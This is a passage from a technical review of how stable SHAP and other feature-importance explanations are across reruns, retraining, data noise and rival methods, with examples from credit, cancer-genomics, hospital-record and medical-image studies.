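| Data set | People | Features | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Onset of diabetes |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Bad credit risk |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | Serious late payment within two years |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | Income above $50,000 |

They trained five types of model on each dataset: a single decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a simple neural network, and FT-Transformer, a more elaborate neural network designed for tables. By default, they used 100 reference cases and ran SHAP five times. Five runs make ten pairs of lists for each borrower, so the 9,000 test borrowers in Give Me Some Credit give 90,000 comparisons.

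The researchers point out that the explanation seed doesn't separate the two kinds of sampling. But three of the four data sets have ten features or fewer, and on those Kernel SHAP tried every combination of features (256 for eight features and 1,024 for ten). Any disagreement between its runs on those three must come from the sampling of reference cases. Both kinds of sampling contribute only on the fourth data set, German Credit.

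### Measuring how far two lists disagree

Suppose two runs give a loan applicant these scores, in percentage points:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Savings | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Loan amount | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Loan duration | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Credit history | 1.0 | 1.0 |

No score moves by more than 0.3 points. But the main reason changes from the checking account to savings, and loan duration replaces the loan amount in the top three.

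Hwang and colleagues use three measures of disagreement. The *distance between score vectors* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the scores. Here it is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.5 points. This is small next to a total of 20.7 points, so an analyst who looked only at the distance would call the explanation stable.

The *Jaccard distance* compares the sets of top features and ignores their order. It is 1 minus the fraction of all listed features that appear in both sets. The two runs share two of their top three features and list four different features in total, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. For a top three, the distance can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, which correspond to lists that differ by zero, one, two or three features.

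*Rank-biased overlap* takes the order into account and gives more weight to the top of the list. At each depth *ℓ*, let *A*<sub>ℓ</sub> be the share of features that the two lists have in common down to that point. For *d* features, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d A_d$$

A smaller *p* puts more weight near the top. In the example, the shares are 0 for the top feature, 1/2 for the top two, 2/3 for the top three, and 1 for the top four and beyond. The researchers set *p* to 1 − 1/*d*, which is 0.8 for five features. This gives an overlap of about 0.68 and a disagreement (1 minus the overlap) of about 0.32.

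### How much disagreement is a lot

A Jaccard distance of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what distance to expect by chance. For comparison, Hwang and colleagues generate random explanations and measure how much they differ.

For rankings, the paper uses the *Mallows model*, which starts from one true order and shuffles it. The probability of a ranking is proportional to *q* raised to the number of feature pairs in the wrong order. With *q* = 0.3, a ranking with one such pair is 30% as likely as the true order, and a ranking with two is 9% as likely. The paper tries values of *q* from 0.3 to 0.5, chosen to match the variation seen in SHAP. For the top three features in German Credit, the mildest shuffling (*q* = 0.3) gives an average Jaccard distance of 0.298, and any pair of runs with a larger distance counts as exceeding the baseline.

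This threshold is easy to exceed. The smallest distance above zero is 0.5, so any change in the membership of the top three exceeds the baseline. By the definition of the Mallows model, two rankings drawn with *q* = 0.3 have different top threes about 57% of the time. If SHAP's runs exceed the baseline in half of the comparisons, they are about as unstable as these artificial rankings. That result doesn't mean that half of the lists are worse than noise. The researchers describe the thresholds as reference points and don't present them as statistical tests.

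The baseline for the distance between scores divides 40 points of credit among the features at random, with most going to the top third on average. With German Credit's 16 features, the lowest threshold is about 13 points. That is very high, given that none of the six scores in the table for applicant 187 moved by more than 8 points. The worked example shows that the paper is right to conclude that score distances hide instability. But its results exaggerate the contrast, because this baseline redistributes credit freely while the other only shuffles a shared order.

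The baseline is more useful for judging individual applicants. For each one, the researchers averaged the disagreement over all ten pairs of runs and calculated how often the Mallows model would produce at least that much disagreement. The figure was 0.2% for applicant 187 and 68% for the median applicant. The median applicant had three features that were in the top three in at least four of the five runs, while applicant 187 had none. So applicant 187 is an extreme case, and most applicants in the data set would have received much the same reasons each time.

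### How often the reasons changed

The share of people whose leading feature changes is easier to interpret, because it needs no baseline. For FT-Transformer with 100 randomly drawn reference cases, the results were:

| Data set | People whose top feature differed in at least one of five runs | Pairs of runs with different top features |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 11.4% | 5.9% |
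| Give Me Some Credit | 67.7% | 42.9% |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, two SHAP runs gave different main reasons in more than four out of ten comparisons, although the model had not changed. The first column is always at least as high as the second because it counts a person even if only one run differs from the others.

On German Credit, the set of top two features differed between runs in 14% of comparisons, the top three in 26% and the top five in 46%, averaged over four ways of choosing the reference cases. A lender who has to state four or five reasons will therefore see more changes than one who states two. But the distance between scores exceeded its baseline in at most about 0.2% of comparisons in every setting with 100 or more reference cases.

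Retraining the model generally changed the feature lists more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small data sets, German Credit and Diabetes, though not for every model type. Rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two large data sets. Hwang and colleagues also found that the lists disagreed most for neural networks.

A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. The researchers compared people whose predicted probability was above 90% or below 10% with people between 40% and 60%. On the Give Me Some Credit data set, several types of model gave lists that were no more stable, or even less stable, for the confident predictions. A likely reason is that many of these predictions are close to the baseline. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in that data set ran into serious trouble, so a model might give a typical borrower a risk of 3% against an average of 7%. SHAP then divides a net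 difference of only four percentage points among ten features, and small errors can easily change their order.

The 67.7% covers all the test borrowers, but a lender would accept most of them, and accepted borrowers would never ask for reasons. Refused borrowers have higher predicted risks, which leave more to explain, so their lists may be more stable. The paper doesn't report a separate figure for them. Applicant 187's explanation was unstable despite a confident prediction of high risk, but one case doesn't show how often that happens.

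### Larger and better-chosen background samples

The SHAP software's documentation suggests that 100 randomly drawn reference cases are enough. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, using a neural network that predicts death in hospital from intensive-care measurements. Their data covered 44,918 admissions to a hospital in Boston. For each sample size from 100 to 1,000 reference cases, they drew 100 different samples and used each one to explain the model's predictions for the same patients.

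With 1,000 reference cases instead of 100, the variance of the scores for age fell from 153 to 11, and for lactate from 22.6 to 3.1. A fall of about this size is expected, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of cases. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so ten times as many cases reduce it only by a factor of about three, but they require ten times as much computation.

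The global ranking also became steadier, but not evenly. Yuan and colleagues divided the ranking into quarters and measured how much the membership of each quarter overlapped between runs, with 1 meaning identical sets:

| Reference cases | Top quarter | Second | Third | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Features in the middle of the ranking can move up or down, and the features just above and below them often have similar importance. Even with 1,000 cases, the order of features within each quarter of the ranking changed much more than which features were in it. It is therefore safer to say that lactate is among the top five features than that it is fourth.

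Hwang and colleagues got similar results for individual predictions. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 reference cases and in 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using all 313 training patients as reference cases eliminated virtually all the disagreement that exceeded the baselines. On German Credit, the neural networks' top three features still differed in about 9–13% of comparisons when all 790 training applicants were used. Since every run then used the same reference cases, the remaining disagreement probably came from the sampling of feature combinations.

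Using every combination of features and every reference case takes little computation for a small problem. With eight features and 313 reference cases, an explanation takes about 80,000 predictions (256 combinations times 313 cases), which a computer can make quickly. Explaining one borrower in the Give Me Some Credit dataset this way would take about 37 million predictions (1,024 combinations times 36,000 training cases).

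Analysts therefore look for small samples that represent the whole data set well. Compress Then Explain (CTE) selects reference cases whose distribution resembles that of the full data. With CTE, the top feature changed for 62.0% of Give Me Some Credit borrowers, compared with 67.7% with random draws. On German Credit and Diabetes, the share was slightly higher with CTE than with random draws.

K-means, an older method, sorts the training data into 100 clusters and uses the centre of each as a reference case. The centres barely change between runs, so the explanations barely change either. But these explanations often differ more from those based on the full training data than explanations from random samples do. Each centre is an average of several people, which smooths out unusual combinations of income, debt and age and may describe nobody in the data. A lender who only reran the method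 would see the explanations agree and probably conclude that they were accurate.

The evidence for this drift comes from two of the data sets, Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit, and is weaker for the neural networks. The researchers computed some of the full-data explanations in separate runs. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the predictions implied by the two sets of scores differed by up to 22 percentage points, so the two explanations may not have described quite the same model. For the tree-based models, the differences were only rounding errors.

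Some researchers prefer *conditional* SHAP, which fills in missing values with ones that fit the known values, so that a very old applicant doesn't get a first-time borrower's credit history. But it still relies on sampling, and in a comparison on the Diabetes dataset, the top feature changed for 10.1% of patients with conditional SHAP and 13.9% with ordinary SHAP when the model was FT-Transformer. With the simple neural network, it changed for 12.7% and 16.5%. The two methods used different sampling settings, so the small advantage of conditional SHAP may not come from the conditioning.

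### Rerunning compared with retraining

The researchers who retrained models on the breast tumour data also checked how much of the instability came from SHAP itself. They ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one neural network, each time with 50 different reference cases. They compared the results with those from 20 separately trained networks, counting a pair of features as unstable if its flip rate was above 10%.

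| What changed | Unstable pairs out of 435 | Average flip rate | Worst perimeter and worst area |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP rerun with 50 reference cases | 47 (11%) | 3% | 0% |
| SHAP rerun with 200 reference cases | 18 (4%) | 2% | 0% |
| Network retrained | 380 (87%) | 28% | 40% |

Retraining the network made about eight times as many feature pairs unstable as rerunning SHAP did. Perimeter and area never changed order when SHAP was rerun on the same network, so their changes of order in retrained networks reflect real differences between the networks. A hospital that kept the same model and used 200 reference cases could have produced almost the same global ranking every time.

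This seems to conflict with the results for Give Me Some Credit, where rerunning changed the lists more than retraining did. Dataset size is one possible explanation. Retraining generally caused more change in the tumour data (569 samples), German Credit (988) and Diabetes (392), while rerunning caused more in the two data sets with about 45,000 people. This makes sense because retrained models tend to differ less when the data set is large, but the sample of reference cases is still only 100. A sample that size also represents a large data set slightly less well than a small one. In Diabetes, 100 cases are nearly a third of the training data, so any two samples share many patients.

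But this comparison of five data sets doesn't show that size is the cause, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. The data sets also differ in the number of features, how rare the outcome is and how close the leading features are to each other. A better test would train models on 500, 5,000 and 36,000 people from the same data set and see where the balance shifts.

Another of their experiments shows that rerunning SHAP can also change the explanations a great deal in small data sets. It used records of 420 patients, with 278 features each, from a data set on irregular heart rhythms. Over five runs on the same neural network, the top feature changed for 52–55% of the test patients, and the top three features differed in 78–84% of the comparisons. The 1,024 combinations sampled are a tiny share of those possible with 278 features, so having few patients evidently doesn't protect against sampling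 noise. The researchers didn't retrain the models in this experiment, and retraining might have changed the lists more.

The tumour study looked at global rankings, while the loan study looked at local lists. Averaging over patients cancels part of the noise in a global ranking. For example, if the reference cases happen to be older than usual, age gets less credit for old patients and more for young ones, so the average may hardly change. Local lists aren't averaged, so their noise doesn't cancel. A global ranking that barely changes on a rerun is therefore poor evidence that the reasons given to one applicant are stable.

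### Sampling until the top features are settled

Most SHAP software uses the same number of samples whether features' importance scores are far apart or nearly tied. Statisticians have developed a procedure that instead keeps sampling until the top *K* features are correct with a stated probability, such as 90%.

It relies on the fact that some SHAP estimators compute each score as an average of many sampled contributions, so that every score has a measurable margin of error. After an initial round, the procedure tests whether each of the top *K* features is ahead of those below it by more than chance would explain. If features *i* and *j* are too close to separate, it estimates how many samples each of them needs:

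$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

The two *φ*s are the features' scores, and *σ* is the standard deviation of a single sampled contribution. The constant *z* depends on the permitted error rate and is 1.645 for 10%. If savings scores 0.5 points higher than the checking account and single contributions have a standard deviation of 5 points, each feature needs about 540 samples. If the difference is only 0.25 points, each needs about 2,160.

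The procedure discards the old samples for the two features and draws new ones, because repeated testing on the same data would produce too many false successes. This doesn't work for Kernel SHAP, which uses every sample for all the features at once, so there the statisticians use a stricter test that remains valid however often it is repeated.

The researchers tested both versions of the procedure on neural networks for five data sets, explaining 30 cases from each and repeating every explanation 50 times. When the procedure produced a result, its error rate stayed within the permitted limit. But with that limit set at 10%, the stricter version could not settle the order of the top five features within its budget for at least one case in every data set.

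The same tests can check an existing explanation. For more than a quarter of the applicants in German Credit, they could not confirm even the top-ranked feature at a 5% error rate. A lender could not honestly give those applicants a single main reason without more sampling. If the exact scores of two features are equal, more sampling will not settle their order.

The guarantee covers the ranking that exact SHAP scores would give for one model, one person and one choice of background data. If the software uses the same 100 reference cases throughout, a verified ranking is correct for a comparison with those 100 people but may be wrong for a comparison with all the training data. The guarantee also doesn't carry over when the model is retrained, because the procedure can verify opposite rankings for two retrained models, each correct for its own model.

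TreeSHAP often makes the sampling unnecessary for models built from trees. One version uses the training-case counts recorded in the trees, so it needs no background data and gives the same answer on every run. Another version compares each person with a background set. It is exact for that set, but its answer changes if the analyst draws a new one. Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose estimators even for their tree models so that they could treat all five model types alike. A lender with an XGBoost model could therefore avoid much of the variation they measured by using TreeSHAP. Retraining can still change the order of the features even when the scores are exact, as happened with the XGBoost models of the tumour data.

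## Cancer and hospital-record models explained under noise, missing data and rival methods

A model's explanations can change when a hospital's data changes, even if the SHAP scores are exact and the random seed is fixed. Next year's patients will differ from this year's, instruments make errors, and no patient gets every test. Researchers simulate these conditions by leaving out patients, adding noise or deleting values, and then measure how much of the explanation stays the same.

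Gene data are a hard case because a model may have thousands of features but only a few hundred patients to learn from. In *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026) compared six explanation methods on models that predict how long cancer patients will live. They used 6,248 tumour samples from 15 types of cancer, with 287 to 918 samples per type. The features were the activity levels of 2,000 genes.

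For each cancer, the researchers divided the patients into five groups and trained five neural networks, leaving out a different group each time. They did this for ten divisions, which gave 50 networks, and used each method to list the 100 most important genes in each network. The networks were only moderately accurate. Given two patients, a typical network correctly predicted which one would live longer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

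Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP add up how strongly the prediction responds to each gene on the way from a reference point to the actual patient. DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass the prediction back through the network's layers, dividing it among the inputs. DeepSHAP's division approximates Shapley values. The last method, permutation importance, shuffled each gene's values five times.

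### How many genes two lists share

Two random lists of 100 genes out of 2,000 have five genes in common on average. The *Kuncheva index* corrects for this luck. If two lists of *k* features out of *n* share *r* of them, the index is

$$K = \frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n}$$

Here *k*²/*n* is 5, so the index is (*r* − 5)/95. Identical lists score 1, random lists score about 0, and lists with no gene in common score −0.05.

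Permutation importance had a median index of about 0.02 across the 15 cancers, or about seven shared genes, only two more than random lists would have. DeepSHAP was the most stable method overall. Its median was above 0.41, or about 44 shared genes, in lower-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour. The networks predicted survival unusually well for this cancer, so 0.41 is not typical of the others.

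All six methods explained the same networks, so differences in training can't account for the gap between the methods. But even DeepSHAP's glioma lists differed in more than half of their genes, probably in part because the networks were trained on different patients.

Zuo and colleagues attribute the failure of permutation importance to correlation between genes, which work in groups whose activity rises and falls together. Shuffling one gene creates combinations that no real tumour has, and the network's predictions for them may be meaningless. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that shuffling one gene hardly changes the accuracy because hundreds of others carry similar information. A fifth of the patients with one cancer is only 57 to 184 people, and with so few, five shuffles may not be enough to tell a tiny effect from chance. Shuffling each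 gene 500 times, or shuffling related genes together, would help show which explanation is right.

Permutation importance can also be stable with this kind of data. Gan and colleagues trained models on 100 random splits of each of their data sets and measured how much the top features overlapped, with 1 meaning identical lists. On one set of DNA data, permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable on all the data sets.

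### Picking biomarkers from an unstable list

A laboratory that takes candidate biomarkers from one DeepSHAP list for glioma should expect fewer than half of them to appear in the list from another network. An average overlap of 44 genes could mean that about 42 genes are in every list and random genes fill the other places, or that about 230 genes each appear in 44% of the lists and none is dependable. The Kuncheva index is the same in both cases, so the laboratory should count how many of the 50 lists contain each gene. By chance alone, a gene would be in two or three.

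Genes can be relevant even when the lists overlap little. In a typical DeepSHAP list for glioma, 96 of the 100 genes had a statistically significant link with survival when tested one at a time. So many genes are linked to survival in this cancer that different lists could predict it about equally well. That may be good enough for a test that only has to predict survival, but not for a researcher who plans to spend years studying a single gene.

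Checking the genes against the literature afterwards provides little protection, because a researcher can find plenty of support even for an unreliable list. Lists from permutation importance overlapped hardly more than random ones, but they still contained about 29 survival-linked genes in the median cancer, compared with 37.5 for DeepSHAP. They also had 122 matches in four databases of cancer genes and drug targets, only 13% fewer than the best method's 139.5.

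Zuo and colleagues conclude that stability can serve as a practical proxy for biological validity. More stable explanations did tend to contain more survival-linked genes, even after the researchers adjusted for the networks' accuracy. LRP is an exception, since it ranked third for stability but found only about 26 such genes, fewer than permutation importance. Resampling is also a limited test, because any two networks from the same division shared three quarters of their available training patients, and a chance pattern in those patients could easily recur in most of the lists. Patients from another hospital would provide a better test.

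The study also found that more accurate networks had more stable explanations in some cancers (rank correlations above 0.7) but not in others. Gan and colleagues found a significant link between accuracy and stability in only two of their data sets. Explanations therefore need testing even when the model is accurate.

### Deleting values and adding noise

Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026), in *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, tested the effect of missing data. Their records covered 568 patients with blood in the urine, 201 of whom had bladder cancer. They deleted 10%, 20% and 30% of the values at random and compared their own program, CACTUS, with standard ones such as LightGBM. The lists they published for the whole group show how many top features stayed the same as before the deletions:

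| Values deleted | CACTUS, top ten | LightGBM, top ten | CACTUS, top three | LightGBM, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 20% | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

CACTUS is clearly more stable than LightGBM in its top ten features, the result Andrys-Ölek and colleagues emphasise, but the two programs hardly differ in the top three. LightGBM kept the same feature in first place until 30% of the values were deleted, while the first feature in CACTUS changed after the smallest deletion.

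CACTUS's advantage in the top ten probably comes from reducing each measurement to "high" or "low" and scoring how well each feature separates the patients with cancer from the others. Missing values for one feature should then have little effect on the score of another, and correlated features don't lower each other's scores. But such scores give little information about how features work in combination.

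Random deletion is also milder than the way data go missing in hospitals. Doctors order a test when they suspect a problem, so a missing value is often related to the patient's condition. A more realistic evaluation would delete values in the patterns found in real records, or remove a whole group of test results at once, as happens when a laboratory loses a batch of samples.

In August 2026, researchers reported that SHAP results for a LightGBM model of 1,100 patients with various cancers were fairly stable when they added random noise to the data and left out some of the features. The lists of selected features had an average Jaccard index of 0.778 (1 minus the Jaccard distance used for the loan applicants), which means that two lists of equal length would share about 88% of their features. The rank correlation was 0.858.

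One gene, SPRR1B, kept appearing in the results when noise was added to the data. This suggests that the finding doesn't depend on exact measurements, but it doesn't confirm that the model had captured a robust biological signal, as the researchers concluded. Every noisy version of the data contained the same 1,100 patients, so if SPRR1B was linked to the outcome only by chance in this group, that link was in every version too. Testing whether the finding applies to anyone else requires new patients.

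### Heat maps of degraded images

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, reports similar tests on images. The study, led from the University of Genoa, used chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions, with eight neural networks and ten explanation methods. The team degraded the images by lowering contrast, compressing them as JPEG files, or adding speckle noise like that from a faulty sensor.

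To compare the heat maps from before and after, they used pixel-by-pixel distance, *structural similarity* and their own measure, *spatial agreement*. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and local patterns roughly as the eye does. Spatial agreement blurs each map slightly, so that highlighting a neighbouring pixel counts as nearly the same, and then compares how the importance is spread over the image. The last two measures equal 1 for identical maps.

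These are the results for one network, ResNet50, on the skin images. Its accuracy on the original images was 0.91.

| Disturbance | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++, spatial agreement | Grad-CAM++, structural similarity | SmoothGrad, spatial agreement | SmoothGrad, structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
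| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Repetto and colleagues stress that lowering image contrast can change explanations considerably even when it barely affects accuracy. The size of the change depends on the network. Grad-CAM++ maps stayed nearly the same with ResNet50, but their structural similarity was only 0.58 with ConvNeXt, although its accuracy was still 0.93.

The results for JPEG compression and speckle noise are harder to interpret. A fall in accuracy from 0.91 to 0.77 means the network changed its answer for at least 14% of the images. The heat maps for those images should probably change too, so an average over all images mixes justified changes with unjustified ones.

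SmoothGrad's scores hardly depend on how the image is disturbed. The researchers also changed the images by less than 1% of the brightness range, in ways designed to distort the explanation without changing the network's answer. SmoothGrad scored 0.78 and 0.62 with ResNet50, almost the same as for lower contrast. SmoothGrad adds random noise to an image many times and averages the maps, so the noise may account for much of the difference between the maps before and after a disturbance. Running it twice on the original image would show how much.

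The methods' ranking also depends on the measure. SmoothGrad looks worse than Grad-CAM++ in the table, but under JPEG compression its pixel-by-pixel distance was 9.6, against 25.9 for Grad-CAM++. This may be because Grad-CAM++ colours large areas while SmoothGrad marks scattered points, so the same relative change adds up to a larger distance for Grad-CAM++. Repetto and colleagues recommend using several measures.

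### The disagreement problem

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same model and data. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named this problem and reported interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

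The interviewees cared about which features were at the top, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of top features that two lists have in common, while *rank agreement* counts only the features in the same position in both.

They then compared six methods on COMPAS, a data set of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. The task was to predict whether a defendant had a high risk score for reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, explanations of a neural network's predictions had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning the two methods ranked the features in partly reversed order. Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers calculated it for the top five of only seven features. Two random top-five lists would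 share 3.6 features on average, an agreement of 0.71. Unlike the Kuncheva index, feature agreement doesn't correct for this chance overlap.

Some of the methods disagreed because they measure different things. Suppose a model adds 2 points of risk for each earlier conviction and subtracts 0.5 points for each year of age. For a 40-year-old with one conviction, two different rankings of these features are correct. A method that measures the effect of a small change ranks convictions first, because 2 is more than 0.5. A method that multiplies this effect by the feature's value ranks age first, because 40 years subtract 20 points and one conviction adds only 2. In the COMPAS tests, methods of the same kind consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with those of the other kind.

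### Rival explanations of hospital records

Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, applied the same measures to electronic medical records from two hospitals in Queensland, Australia. The two tasks were to predict whether a child would be back in hospital within 30 days and whether an adult on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours. They compared SHAP with the weights of a Lasso regression and with Deep Taylor decomposition, a method that passes a neural network's prediction back through its layers.

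Their lists of the top five features overlap as follows:

| Pair of explanations | Readmission: shared features | In the same position | Deterioration: shared features | In the same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and Lasso weights | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP and Deep Taylor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lasso weights and Deep Taylor | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SHAP, the Lasso weights and Deep Taylor all ranked the number of previous hospital stays first for readmission. For deterioration, SHAP and the Lasso weights ranked the length of the current stay first, while Deep Taylor ranked the patient's level of consciousness first.

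Some of this disagreement may come from the models rather than the explanation methods. Brankovic and colleagues also used three different models (a Lasso regression, XGBoost and a neural network), and they acknowledge that different models may pick different features from a correlated group. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows how large that effect can be. Across 20 data sets, when two models made the same prediction, their top three reasons differed in 76.8% of cases and had no feature in common in 8.0%. To compare explanation methods, a researcher has to apply them to the same model.

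Brankovic and colleagues also checked the readmission lists against five predictors that senior health administrators had suggested. They found at least three of these among the top features for SHAP and for Deep Taylor, but only one for Lasso. This makes the SHAP and Deep Taylor explanations more plausible to experts, but it doesn't show that they describe their models better. The Lasso weights are part of the model, so in that sense they describe it accurately even where they differ from what the administrators expected.

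### Choosing between methods that disagree

In 2022, practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people several pairs of explanations, each pair for the same prediction, and most of the pairs conflicted. In 86% of the responses about how to resolve conflicts, people either relied on a rule of thumb, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

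Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for deciding whether two explanation methods really disagree. The analyst first makes sure that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. For example, one method may explain a probability while the other explains the score from which the model computes it. Next, she compares how the methods fill in absent features and which reference cases they use. She then runs each method with many more samples to see how much of the conflict is sampling error. Only the conflict that remains after these steps counts as real disagreement.

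Often little disagreement will remain, because two accurate methods that calculate the same quantity must give the same answer. The procedure is therefore more useful for explaining a disagreement than for choosing a method, and the analyst still has to decide which quantity she needs. SHAP compares a patient with the reference cases, and permutation importance measures a feature's effect on the model's accuracy, so neither directly shows how a slightly higher lactate level would change the prediction. The simplest way to find that out is to change the lactate value and run the model again. An average of the three quantities would mean very little.

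Other researchers look for agreement between methods. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods fill in absent features and treat joint effects, and searches for groups of cases in which the explanations agree. This could help a hospital identify patients for whom the choice of method hardly matters. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods agree more. That changes the model to suit the explanations, and the methods could still make the same mistakes. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that methods that agree can all be wrong, but that strong disagreement is a warning that a single explanation needs more checks.

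### What a fair stability test requires

Noise added to a patient's record to test an explanation must produce a record that a real patient could have. If repeated blood pressure readings usually differ by about 5 points, the noise should be about that large. Related measurements must also change together. Adding noise to each measurement independently could raise a patient's mean blood pressure above her systolic pressure, which is impossible. The model was not trained on such patients, so a strange explanation for one reveals little about how the model makes predictions for real patients.

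For a noise test to show that an explanation is unstable, the prediction must also stay nearly the same. If noise raises a patient's predicted risk from 30% to 45% against a baseline of 10%, SHAP divides 35 percentage points among the features instead of 20, so the explanation should change. A researcher could keep only the patients whose predicted risk moves by less than two percentage points and report how many she excluded. Even then, some changes in the explanation are justified, because a patient's predicted risk may stay at 30% for different reasons if her lactate gets worse while her blood pressure improves.

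A model's average accuracy can stay steady across retraining while its predictions for individual patients change. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained models 100 times in simulations and on records of heart attack patients. Neural networks and logistic regression often had similar overall accuracy, but the networks' predictions for individual patients varied much more. Changing only the random numbers used in training could move a patient's predicted risk about as much as training on a new sample of patients. When a stability test requires retraining the model, researchers should therefore check whether each patient's prediction has changed before attributing a changed explanation to the explanation method.

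The results should cover both the top few features and the whole list, since the two can lead to different conclusions, as they did for CACTUS and LightGBM. For local explanations, they should include the share of patients whose main reason changes. The measure should correct for chance, especially when the lists include most of the features. The researcher should also rerun the explanation on undisturbed data as a control, because otherwise the method's own randomness looks like an effect of the disturbance.

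### A clinical ranking that its authors called stable

Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur (2026), in *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning*, studied 5,066 patients with acute infections at a hospital in Mongolia. Their models used information from admission to predict how much each patient would improve by discharge, on a four-level scale. They trained the models on patients from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on patients from 2024. The SHAP rankings for the two periods had a rank correlation of 0.991, which they describe as very high stability over time.

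This test changed only the patients. The same model produced both rankings, and the researchers fixed all the random seeds. They didn't add measurement errors, delete values or use data from another hospital. Agreement between the two periods shows that the model used the features in much the same way for the new patients as for the earlier ones. It doesn't show that a new model trained on the 2024 patients would produce the same ranking.

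The high correlation is also weak evidence about the order at the top of the list. The model seems to have had 11 features, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of 11 gives a correlation of 0.991. In a second test, Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur calculated the ranking for many random samples of the training patients. Condition on admission was first every time, but the month of admission and the patient's age had average ranks of 2.42 and 2.58. If they always took second and third place between them, as these averages suggest, age was ahead of month in about 42% of the samples, so their order was close to random.

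Condition on admission, the top-ranked feature, is part of the outcome's definition, because the researchers calculated improvement from the difference between a patient's condition on admission and at discharge. A patient who arrives with a mild illness, for instance, has no room to improve on their scale. The researchers nevertheless regard the feature's top rank as a sign that the model is consistent with medical reasoning.

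The model also predicted poorly. It was exactly right for 54.6% of the 2024 patients, while always guessing the most common level would have been right for 62.9%. Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur say it isn't ready for clinical use. They also report that permutation importance was negative for some features, including month and age, which SHAP ranked second and third. The model therefore relied heavily on two features that seem to have made its predictions worse.

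## Explanations that are repeatable but wrong

An explanation can stay the same on every run and still give credit to a feature the model never uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed this with health survey records of 25,535 people in the United States. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The records also contained body mass index (BMI), which they left out of the model. One standard way of computing SHAP scores gave BMI a score of zero for everybody, but the other gave BMI part of the credit and gave less to the features the model used.

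For a linear model with five features, an analyst can calculate both kinds of score without random sampling, so sampling noise doesn't explain why BMI is in the list. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same records will find it there again.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

The two calculations differ in how they fill in features treated as absent. *Independent* (or interventional) filling-in, the ordinary SHAP procedure, takes values from the reference cases regardless of the patient's known values. *Conditional* (or observational) filling-in, used in conditional SHAP, takes only values that tend to occur with the known ones. Suppose the only known value is a patient's BMI of 40. Independent filling-in gives her the waist circumference of a randomly chosen person, while conditional filling-in gives her a large one. Because the model uses waist circumference, her BMI changes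 the expected prediction under conditional filling-in and is credited for that change.

For example, a model with two features might output *x*₁ and ignore *x*₂. Both features follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For one patient, both equal 2. If only *x*₂ is known, the best guess for *x*₁ is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, independent |
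|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| *x*₂ only | 1.8 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

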